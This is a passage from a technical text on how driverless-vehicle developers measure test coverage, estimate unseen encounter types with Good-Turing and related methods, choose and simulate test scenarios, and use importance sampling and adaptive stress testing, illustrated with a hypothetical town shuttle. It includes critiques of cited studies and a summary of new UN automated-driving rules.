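The shuttle's developers could instead list conditions in the world. Suppose they simulate floods and vary five parameters: water depth, light, rain, the shuttle's speed and the distance at which the water comes into view. Dividing each parameter into eight ranges, or *bins*, gives 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations of all five.

*Combinatorial coverage*, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have promoted for software testing, is the share of combinations of a given size that the tests reach. The size makes an enormous difference:

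| Items on the list | Number of items | Fewest tests that reach them all | Most that 1,000 tests can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 40 | 8 | 100% |
| Pairs of bins | 640 | 64 | 100% |
| Triples | 5,120 | 512 | 100% |
| Sets of four | 20,480 | 4,096 | 24.4% |
| Full combinations | 32,768 | 32,768 | 3.1% |

Eight tests can reach every bin if the first test puts all five parameters in their first bin, the second puts them all in their second bin, and so on. The developers can reach every pair in 64 tests by running each combination of depth and light once and setting the other three parameters by a rule that never repeats a pair. Fewer tests could not reach every bin or every pair. A thousand randomly chosen tests would probably miss some triples.

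If the shuttle fails whenever the water is deep and the light is poor, any set of tests that covers all pairs of settings will include that combination. If it fails only at one setting of all five parameters, a thousand tests have at most a 3.1 per cent chance of including it. Developers can't say which row of the table is adequate unless they know how many conditions must combine to cause a failure, and they generally don't know this for a learned system.

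Shekar and Arab (2025), for example, report only the equivalent of the first row in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran 1,024 simulated encounters for a simple automated driver, varying the car's speed (7 bins), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5 bins), the angle of approach (8 bins), the initial distance (9 bins) and the time of appearance (6 bins). Their Scenario Coverage Index is the share of each parameter's bins that were tested, averaged over the five parameters. It came to 1.0, which they describe as "100% parameter space coverage".

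Those bins form 15,120 full combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8 per cent of them. Nine well-chosen runs could also have scored 1.0. The researchers also report, more informatively, that they tested 87 per cent of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as a high speed with little time before a collision. That figure depends on how they identified them. The driver collided in 127 of the runs, or 12.4 per cent, so a system can get a perfect coverage score and still be dangerous.

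### Lists of driving conditions

Real traffic is hard to describe with five parameters, because the number of road users keeps changing. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) note that developers usually count conditions one at a time or in combinations of two or three. They instead represent a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and links show who is ahead of whom in the same lane, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way.

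They then compare recorded scenes with a hand-made set of typical arrangements, such as two cars in one lane and a third alongside, and calculate what percentage of the nodes these arrangements cover. This can also reveal gaps in the set, when a road user fits none of the arrangements. Their second method replaces the hand-made set with a neural network that learns to place similar scenes close together, so that analysts can look for clusters and outliers. The network learns its own measure of similarity, however, and two scenes that it places together may still call for different responses.

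Coverage can also be measured against an existing list of situations. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of conflict from a large US study of human drivers, including 17 types of rear-end conflict. People label a small number of ten-second scenes by type, and the researchers use these labels to adapt a model that interprets images and text. That model labels many more scenes, and a smaller model learns to predict its labels from data that the vehicle's software has already computed. Measuring coverage across a whole fleet then takes little extra computation, but the smaller model can learn the larger one's mistakes.

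An advantage of the borrowed list is that the vehicle's developer did not write it. However, its categories mostly describe how vehicles' paths meet. If a shuttle ignored a worker's hand signals and hit a crossing car, the crash would fall under intersecting paths, along with collisions that have nothing to do with hand signals.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) starts from conditions in which a car might fail to detect pedestrians. A language model generates a list of these conditions, and an engineer reviews it. Each condition gets a weight that increases with how severe a failure would be, how often the condition is likely to arise, how hard the pedestrian is to detect, and how much people might wrongly rely on the system. Testers then examine the images with the highest total weights and report which conditions had too few images to support a conclusion.

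Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a car's camera. Of the 200 images with the highest weights, 98.5 per cent showed a critical failure, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 random ones. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a missed pedestrian counted as critical only if the image belonged to one of the listed conditions. Only 366 of the 1,000 images did, so about 37 per cent of randomly selected images would have shown a critical failure even if the detector had missed someone in every image. The detector missed a larger share of the pedestrians in the random images (95.5 per cent) than in the selected ones (87.3 per cent).

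Another problem is that Hüger used a detector's own output to label images as containing small pedestrians, crowds or pedestrians near vehicles. An image in which the detector missed every pedestrian, the worst kind of failure, could not receive any of these labels. Hüger acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share weaknesses.

The reporting rule is the most valuable part of the method. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes. The selection included both, so it had full coverage of the available night images but provided negligible evidence about driving at night.

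### Weighting conditions by frequency of use

An ordinary coverage score counts every item on the list equally. To estimate a failure rate, an assessor needs to weight each item by how often it occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that sort inputs into categories and tests the method on underwater and ground vehicles.

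Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same right answer. Many robustness tests check only whether any small change to an input causes a mistake. Because almost no large network is free of mistakes everywhere, they instead measure the proportion of inputs around it that the system gets wrong. Put simply, they then calculate the overall failure rate as before, but they use cells instead of situations and treat the proportion of each cell that the system gets wrong as that cell's failure rate.

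Here is an example with three very large cells for the shuttle's camera (real cells would be much smaller, and there would be far more of them):

| Light | Share of use | Share of images wrong | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
| Darkness | 9.9% | 1% | 0.099% |
| Low sun in the lens | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.239%** |

A plain average of the three error rates would be 17 per cent, about 70 times too high. The weighted figure is the right one for a claim about overall performance, but its accuracy depends on the estimated frequencies. If low sun actually accounts for 1 per cent of use, the weighted figure roughly triples.

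A coverage score weighted by use, like any overall rate, barely changes when rare situations are left out. A test programme that left out contradictory hand signals would still cover 99.995 per cent of trips. If the developers took their frequencies from the shuttle's records, floods would have no weight. Hüger's weights counteract this by including severity, but then the weighted total is no longer a failure rate. A developer who wants to make one claim about all trips and another about hand signals needs a separate coverage figure for each.

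### Checking a coverage figure

A reviewer should first find out who made the list of situations and what they removed, because a situation missing from the list can't lower the coverage score, however common it is on the road. In Hüger's study, the language model's output included a category for pedestrians at crossings, which Hüger dropped because the available signals could not identify it reliably. Hüger discloses this, but a reader who saw only the final coverage figures would not know that crossings were absent.

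The coverage figure depends just as much on how finely each parameter is divided. If the shuttle's developers merged their eight bins per parameter into four, there would be 1,024 full combinations, and the same thousand tests could cover up to 97.7 per cent of them instead of 3.1 per cent. With sixteen bins, the tests could cover at most 0.1 per cent. The developers should therefore fix the bins before testing and justify the boundaries by how the system behaves, for example by the depth at which water becomes dangerous.

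Coverage also treats a cell as finished after one test, which is reasonable only if the system behaves the same way throughout the cell. Suppose the shuttle fails in one-twentieth of a cell because of a particular reflection on the water. A randomly placed test in that cell has a 95 per cent chance of missing the failure. Developers can check for such variation by running several tests in each of a sample of cells, including some near the cell's edges. If the results within a cell differ, the cell is too large and they should divide it.

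Finally, the reviewer should ask for evidence that tests with higher coverage have found more failures in this kind of system. The test sets compared must be the same size, because larger sets tend to cover more and find more failures. Kim and colleagues recommend using real faults or, where there are too few, faults that researchers introduce on purpose. The shuttle's developers could train several deliberately flawed versions, including one that stops for vehicles but not for water, and check whether their high-coverage tests expose more of the flaws than the same number of random tests.

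## Estimating how much remains unseen

A coverage score leaves out any situation that nobody listed. A log of real encounters contains indirect evidence about those situations, because the number of types seen only once is a clue to how many remain unseen.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the town shuttle's developers log 40,000 encounters with other road users, obstacles and signals over 20 days, and sort them into 600 types. Of these types, 60 occurred exactly once. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next encounter will be of a type that is not in the log. The *Good-Turing estimator* divides the number of types seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

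$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{60}{40{,}000}=0.15\%$$

At 2,000 encounters a day, the shuttle should meet about three a day of a type it has never seen before.

This works because we can treat each logged encounter as the next one to happen and look for its type among the other 39,999. The encounter would have been new if its type occurs nowhere else in the log, which is true of 60 of the 40,000. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) treats the Good-Turing estimator as a special case of this leave-one-out procedure.

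The same procedure can estimate how often the shuttle will meet types it has seen exactly once. An encounter's type appears once among the other encounters only if it appears twice in the full log. If 20 types occurred twice, they account for 40 encounters, or 0.1 per cent of the log, which gives an estimate of two a day. Altogether, about five encounters a day would be of types the shuttle has met at most once, which is too few times to count those types as exercised.

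### The accuracy of the estimate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* collects error bounds that hold whatever the true frequencies are. One of the bounds in that 2023 paper limits how far the missing mass can rise above its average. The estimate can't stray far from its own average either, because changing one observation changes $f_1$ by at most two. Together these facts imply that, with confidence of at least $1-\delta$,

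$$M\le\frac{f_1}{n}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The upper limit for the shuttle's log at 95 per cent confidence is 0.15 + 2.32 = 2.47 per cent, or about 49 new encounters a day. This is 16 times the estimate, because the limit must hold for even the worst possible mix of frequencies. A better estimator would not help much in that worst case. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the Good-Turing estimator's mean squared error can reach about $0.61/n$, and no estimator can guarantee less than $0.25/n$. With 40,000 observations, these correspond to typical errors of 0.39 and 0.25 percentage points, both larger than the estimate itself.

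The developers can get a narrower range from the log. If the counts of different types vary independently, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. Here it is $\sqrt{60+40}/40{,}000$, or 0.025 percentage points, so an approximate 95 per cent range is 0.10 to 0.20 per cent, or two to four new encounters a day. This range is not guaranteed, since no estimator of the missing mass can be reliable in percentage terms for every distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains.

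### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Each input is like an animal caught in the survey, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the code and whether it causes a crash.

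Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library for a week and found no crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance was 0.8 in a million. Any input that exposed a crash would have taken a new path, so the chance that the next input would expose a crash was no higher than these figures.

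The time since the fuzzer last found a new path was a misleading guide to how soon it would find another. At 12 hours, it had found nothing new for 18 minutes, although the estimated wait for a new path was about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes.

Böhme also used a formula from ecology, approximately $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, to estimate how many species were still unseen. For the shuttle, this gives 60²/40 = 90 unseen types. The log would then contain 87 per cent of all types, which account for 99.85 per cent of encounters. On average, each unseen type would occur about once in 60,000 encounters, or once a month.

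### The coupon-collector test

The *coupon collector's problem* is to work out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to complete an album. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use it to decide when developers can stop collecting driving data. They take the frequencies of the known types of scenario, add one hypothetical undiscovered type, whose frequency they choose, and simulate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see every type at least once. If the developers already have more recorded scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, they can stop.

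One of the invented data sets has 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. If the imaginary type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the developers need 46,561 scenarios in the simulation for a 99 per cent chance of a complete set, so they can stop collecting. If it makes up 1 in 100,000, they need 512,982 and have to continue.

When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. The chance that $n$ scenarios all miss a type with frequency $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, so a 99 per cent chance of seeing it takes about $4.6/p$ scenarios. (In the second case this comes to about 460,500. The simulated figure is 11 per cent too high, but the verdict is the same.)

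By this arithmetic, the shuttle's log had a 99 per cent chance of including any particular type that makes up at least 1 in 8,700 encounters. Yet the shuttle may still have three encounters a day of types missing from the log, because the test applies to one unseen type at a time, while the missing mass is the combined probability of them all. Hauer and colleagues also overstate the result when they conclude that, with 99 per cent probability, no such type exists. The 99 per cent is the chance that the data would include the type if it did exist.

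### Many rare causes of failure

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the safety engineer Philip Koopman shows why it matters whether danger comes from a few causes or a great many. Two hypothetical fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The developers test each fleet for a billion miles and fix every cause they see.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
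| Frequency of each cause | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Causes seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all just once |
| Surprises after the fixes | Almost none | One per 1.01 million miles |

Both fleets meet about 1,000 surprises in testing and their developers fix everything they find, but fleet A becomes safe while fleet B hardly improves. Koopman tentatively suggests that real roads are like fleet B. If so, they have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a huge number of rare events together make up a large share of the risk.

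Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which fleet theirs resembles. In fleet B, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would have causes seen only once, so an estimated 99 per cent of future surprises would have new causes. In fleet A, almost certainly no cause would have been seen only once, so the estimate would be zero.

The comparison also assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this and cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He expects the heavy-tail problem to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. He bases this judgement on the industry's record and offers no count of causes to support it.

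### Variety within a type and resemblance to the road

Seeing every type once would still leave much of the variation within each type unseen. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, measure this by estimating the distribution of a manoeuvre's details and the likely error in that estimate. They extracted about 2,800 examples of braking from 60 hours of driving and described each by its average deceleration, change in speed and final speed.

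Reaching the same illustrative level of accuracy required about 800 examples if deceleration was unrelated to the two speeds, and about 28,000 if all three could be related. This one modelling assumption therefore changed the amount of data needed by a factor of 35.

Developers may also want to know whether a set of test scenarios has the same mix of conditions as the road, a property called *representativeness*. One measure is the *total variation distance*:

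$$D=\frac12\sum_s\left|q(s)-p(s)\right|$$

Here $q(s)$ is the share of test scenarios in category $s$, and $p(s)$ is that category's share of real operation. The distance is 0 if the shares match in every category and 1 if testing and real operation have no categories in common.

Nobody knows $p(s)$ exactly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, start with a prior estimate of the mix of scenarios on the road and update it with observed counts. They vary the prior's weight from the equivalent of 5 observations to 20 and report the distance as an interval. An assessor can then see how much the result depends on the prior.

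Their numerical example has 1,600 test scenarios in 32 categories, which combine weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The distance is between 0.001 and 0.005, which looks like an excellent match, but the "observed" road counts appear to be the test scenarios' own. The reported distances closely fit the formula $0.366\times w/(w+1{,}600)$, where $w$ is the weight of the prior estimate. The calculation would produce this formula if the suite were 0.366 away from the prior estimate and the researchers then updated that estimate with the suite itself. Updating this way with no weight on the prior would give a distance of zero for any suite. The example illustrates the method, but it is not evidence that a real suite would score well.

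Like a coverage score weighted by use, the distance barely changes if the tests leave out a rare situation such as contradictory hand signals.

### Types, sampling and harm

All these methods depend on how the developers define the types. If they sorted the shuttle's 40,000 encounters into 50 broad types, probably none would occur only once, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. If they also distinguished weather, light and speed, they might have 4,000 types, 1,200 of them seen only once. The estimate would then be 3 per cent, or 60 encounters a day of types not seen before.

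The best guide to whether two encounters are of the same type is whether they call for the same response. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car can drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the sign. Someone counting types from a log that recorded only "person, pole, stop sign" would count the two as one.

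*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimator to distances, so that an encounter counts as new if no other encounter in the log is close enough to it. This avoids the need for a list, but developers then have to choose a distance measure and a cut-off, and those choices can change the estimate as much as the choice of list would.

The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but real encounters come in clusters. If roadworks last for one day and produce 30 similar encounters, the log contains 30 examples of a type that the shuttle has in effect met only once. The developers can allow for this by leaving out a whole day at a time. If 160 encounters belong to types that occurred on only one day, the estimate rises from 0.15 to 0.4 per cent, or eight new encounters a day.

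Böhme's fuzzer violated the assumption because it was designed to use earlier results to choose its next tests. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that the tests would reach 71.7 per cent of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but they reached 83.3 per cent.

A log of 20 summer days contains no ice, and the number of encounter types seen only once in that log can't be used to estimate how many new types will appear in winter. Simulation can't fill the gap, because a count of simulated encounters measures only the variety that the simulator can generate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing and finds none that could fully replace it.

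Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not show how often new types of encounter cause harm. The shuttle may pass a cyclist towing a canoe without trouble but fail at a flooded underpass. The chance that an encounter is both new and harmful can't exceed the missing mass, but at 0.15 per cent that still allows up to three injuries a day. To show that new types cause fewer than one injury collision per million encounters, the developers would need evidence that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in 1,500 encounters of new types. At three new-type encounters a day, the shuttle would take 500 days just to meet 1,500.

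## Choosing scenarios to test driverless vehicles

The town shuttle has only about three encounters a day of types that are new to it. That is too few for its developers to rely on road driving for test cases, so they have to stage or simulate many of them. To do so, they choose *scenarios*, which are descriptions of how events unfold, with details that testers can vary. In one scenario, the shuttle might approach the underpass at night with water across the road and a cyclist stopping ahead.

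### The four areas of ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a red light that the shuttle obeys | Area 2: hand signals that the shuttle misreads |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd vehicle nobody thought of, which the shuttle would pass safely | Area 3: nobody can name a current example |

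Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas, area 2 (known scenarios) and area 3 (unknown scenarios). They can move a scenario from area 2 to area 1 by improving the system, or avoid it by narrowing the operational design domain. To shrink area 3, they have to discover its scenarios, which moves them into area 2, so area 2 grows for a while before it shrinks.

Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard sets separate tasks for known and unknown scenarios. For known ones, developers test parts such as the sensors and the planning software, and then the whole vehicle. For unknown ones, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests, and developers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If they change the system to remove a hazard, they start the process again.

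The diagram has no scale, so the number of scenarios in an area is a poor guide to the risk. A team that fixes a thousand scenarios that each arise once in a billion trips removes a danger from one trip in a million. Fixing the response to contradictory hand signals would remove a danger from 50 times as many trips.

For this reason, a count of fixed scenarios can't show that a vehicle is safe enough. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), Burton explains that the standard also requires a numerical limit for each safety goal. Burton adds that test cases must represent real use and be able to expose failures. These requirements conflict because a sample of ordinary traffic contains almost no floods, but if testers fill the sample with floods, its results no longer directly show the overall failure rate.

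### From a description to a test

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, turned scenarios into tests by making them more precise in stages:

| Level | Content | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | The shuttle approaches a flooded underpass at night |
| Logical | Parameters and their ranges | Water 0–60 cm deep, visible from 10–60 m away; shuttle at 10–40 km/h |
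| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Water 25 cm deep, visible from 35 m away; shuttle at 30 km/h |

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with an extra level between functional and logical, where engineers put the description into a computer-readable form. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, PEGASUS divided the driving environment into six layers, from road geometry to weather, to make the descriptions systematic.

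The logical scenario involves the most judgement. If the developers end the depth range at 30 cm, no test will contain deeper water, however many they run. If they give only ranges, they can search for failures but can't estimate a failure rate, which also depends on how often each combination of values occurs on the road.

Some concrete scenarios are impossible to pass. At 40 km/h, the shuttle travels 5.6 metres during a half-second reaction time and needs at least another 7.7 metres to stop, even with very hard braking. If the water is visible only from 10 metres away, the shuttle will enter it. The developers therefore have to decide in advance whether this counts as a failure of braking, a failure to approach slowly enough, or neither.

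*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes deciding in two steps whether a vehicle passes. If the vehicle breaks a fixed rule in any test, it fails and the evaluation ends. Otherwise, assessors estimate how likely each hazard is and how badly it could hurt someone, and compare the result with a tolerable level of risk. Claiming safety in individual scenarios requires the fixed rules, while the risk assessment is needed for claims about overall risk.

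### Sources of scenarios

Crash records are an obvious source of test scenarios because the events in them hurt people. But most of them describe the mistakes of human drivers. People seldom misunderstand a road worker who waves them through a red light, so developers who relied on crash records would see little reason to test the shuttle on hand signals. The records also leave out the times when the same circumstances didn't lead to a crash, so on their own they can't show how dangerous those circumstances are.

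Logs of ordinary driving do include those occasions, and developers can use the logs to estimate how often each occurs. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe work that extracts vehicles' paths from city recordings and groups similar ones, which reveals common types of scenario and redundant tests. However, grouping the shuttle's million trips can't produce a flood scenario, because none of the trips included a flood.

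Experts can add floods to the test scenarios by starting from a possible harm, such as passengers trapped in deep water, and working back to the events that could lead to it. This is the main way to cover situations that people foresee but the data doesn't include. It depends on bringing together people with different knowledge, which the engineers of Ariane 5 failed to do.

Language models can help turn the experts' descriptions into tests. Shekar and Arab gave a model written scenarios from a hazard analysis and had it produce code for CARLA, a driving simulator. In an evaluation of 200 scenarios, 94.2 per cent of the code was free of syntax errors, and the score for matching the description was 91.5 per cent. If that score is a share of scenarios, about 17 of the 200 did not match their descriptions. These mismatches are harder to notice than syntax errors because the code still runs.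 If the simulated pedestrian crosses at the wrong moment, for example, the vehicle may pass the test without facing the situation the engineers described.

Developers should record where each scenario came from, because a driving log gives some information about how often a scenario occurs, while a scenario from an expert or a language model needs a separate estimate of its frequency.

### What the UN rules ask for

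Regulators can prescribe test scenarios. The EU's rules, for example, prescribe one in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle. The new UN rules mostly leave the choice of scenarios to manufacturers.

The UN vehicle forum adopted two related texts in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. The forum's vote establishes the regulation, but each country then decides how much of it to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals and was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations opened an objection period in July that runs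 until the end of January 2027.

Under the rules, an automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News reports that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that their test tools are credible. They also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. After release, they must monitor and report how the vehicle performs, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

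According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the negotiators told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The shuttle's manufacturer would therefore choose its own flood scenarios and have to justify the choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the guidance on what evidence would be enough was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revision due in September. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

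This flexibility makes sense for vehicles that operate in very different places, but much then depends on who checks the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a "competent and careful" driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that a safety case could become a documentation exercise without independent assessment. This is a particular risk in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports also asked for data on the distance automated vehicles drive, because crash counts alone can't show how safe they are.

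### Importance sampling

With a simulator, the shuttle's developers could estimate its crash rate by drawing scenarios at their real-world frequencies and counting the crashes. The *relative error* of the estimate is its typical error as a share of the true rate. For rare events, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of crashes, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes. If the true rate is one crash per million trips, that means simulating about 100 million trips.

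*Importance sampling* makes rare events common in the tests and then reduces their weight in the result. Contradictory hand signals occur on one trip in 20,000. If developers include them in half of all simulated trips, the signals become 10,000 times as common, so each crash on a trip with these signals counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

In general, the developers draw $n$ concrete scenarios $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a test distribution $q$, called the *proposal*, and estimate the crash rate as

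$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the shuttle crashes in scenario $x_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the scenario's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the tests. The developers would use the same kind of weight to adjust old results for the planned roadworks.

In the ideal case, the proposal raises the crash rate from one in a million to one in ten and gives every crash the same weight:

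$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/10}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

In 900 runs the developers would see about 90 crashes. Their estimate would be 90/900 × 1/100,000, or one crash per million trips. The relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{900\times 0.1}}=0.1$$

So 900 well-chosen runs give the same precision as 100 million ordinary ones. But to design such a proposal, the developers would need to know where all the crashes are and how likely each one is, which is what they are trying to find out. The weights in a real proposal differ from crash to crash, and the more they differ, the more runs the developers need.

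### Regions the proposal does not reach

The estimate is correct on average only if the proposal can produce every real-world scenario in which the shuttle crashes. Suppose the shuttle crashes once per million trips, with 0.6 of that rate coming from pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and 0.4 from the flooded underpass. The developers design a proposal that targets the pedestrian crashes and never produces a flood.

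If 90 of the 900 runs end in a crash and each crash has equal weight, the estimate is 0.6 per million, with a standard error of 0.06. The developers would report a 95 per cent range of about 0.48 to 0.72, which excludes the true rate. The result looks precise because the standard error measures only the variation among the scenarios they sampled. With 90,000 runs, the range would be ten times narrower but still centred on about 0.6 instead of the true rate.

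A proposal that includes floods very rarely can be just as misleading. Suppose it produces a flood crash once in 100,000 runs. The formula is now correct on average, but there is a 99.1 per cent chance that 900 runs contain no flood crash, in which case the developers will again get about 0.6 per million, which is too low. If a flood crash does occur, its weight of 0.04 adds 44 per million to the estimate, making it about 45 times too high.

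A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, perhaps a tenth, from the ordinary distribution, so that the proposal can reach everything the simulator can produce. But 90 ordinary runs will almost never include a one-in-a-million crash, so the precaution mainly prevents extreme weights. It is more effective to reserve a fixed number of runs for each situation on the developers' list and combine the results according to how often each situation occurs.

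Neither precaution helps with a situation the simulator can't represent. Even for floods, which the developers can simulate, they need to know how often floods happen in the real world to calculate the weight. The shuttle's records contain no floods, so the developers have to get that frequency from elsewhere, such as the town's drainage and rainfall records.

### Searching for failures

Some algorithms learn where failures occur. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced one such approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

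*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. At each moment of a simulated drive, the algorithm chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. It earns a higher reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, and receives a large penalty if the drive ends without a collision. Over many drives it learns to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to a collision}$$

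where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at time $t$. When the disturbances are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the algorithm prefers a pedestrian who hesitates a little to one who sprints at the car.

The most likely collision may still be one that no driver could have avoided, such as when a pedestrian walks into the side of the car. Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward to favour collisions in which the car acted improperly (*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, 2019).

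Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments. To estimate a crash rate, they weighted each outcome by how likely the manoeuvre was in natural traffic.

Ordinary reinforcement learning copes badly with this task because almost every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash, so the algorithm gets very little useful information. Dense reinforcement learning gets its name from removing the uncritical moments from the training data and joining the critical ones together. It was tested with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, where the car responded to simulated traffic in augmented reality. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000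 to 100,000, so a job that takes 100 million ordinary trips would take between 1,000 and 100,000 trips.

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, which here means correct on average for their model of natural traffic. If sudden lane changes are half as common in that model as on real roads, the weights for those manoeuvres will be half what they should be. Hazards that other vehicles don't cause, such as floodwater, need a separate model.

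*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later open-source traffic simulator from a team that includes several of the same researchers, covers a wider range of hazards. It generates dangerous events involving stationary objects as well as moving road users, and it works with other physics simulators and complete driving systems. The researchers designed it to find unknown unsafe events and to estimate crash rates efficiently.

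### Why a search gives no failure rate

A search that only looks for failures gives no such estimate. Suppose adaptive stress testing finds that the shuttle's most likely path to a crash has a probability of 1 in 100 million per trip. There could be another 1,000 paths with a probability of 1 in a billion each. Together they would cause one crash per million trips, a hundred times the rate from the path the search found.

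Counting the failures doesn't show how safe the shuttle is either, because the count also depends on how good the search algorithm is at finding crashes. If 300 of 1,000 searched scenarios end in a crash, a better algorithm could raise that to 600 with no change to the shuttle. A search that finds no crashes may mean that the shuttle is safe or that the search is weak. To tell which, the developers can try the search on deliberately flawed versions of the shuttle, as they would to check a coverage measure.

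Fixing the failures that a search finds may also improve safety less than one would expect from the number of fixes. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of these and improve reliability less than by fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

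Zhao and colleagues compare ordinary driving with scenario-based testing in a simplified model, in which a vehicle has one fault and the developers repair it completely if a test exposes it. Their result is that neither method is always better. Suppose the shuttle's developers have time for 2,000 simulated trips. They can draw them at real-world frequencies or run 100 in each of 20 logical scenarios, of which one is contradictory hand signals and another is following a vehicle:

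| Fault | Chance of finding it in 2,000 ordinary trips | Chance of finding it with 100 runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at 1 in 10 contradictory hand signals, which occur on 1 trip in 20,000 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| Fails on 1 in 1,000 trips that involve following a vehicle, which are 60% of all trips | 70% | 9.5% |

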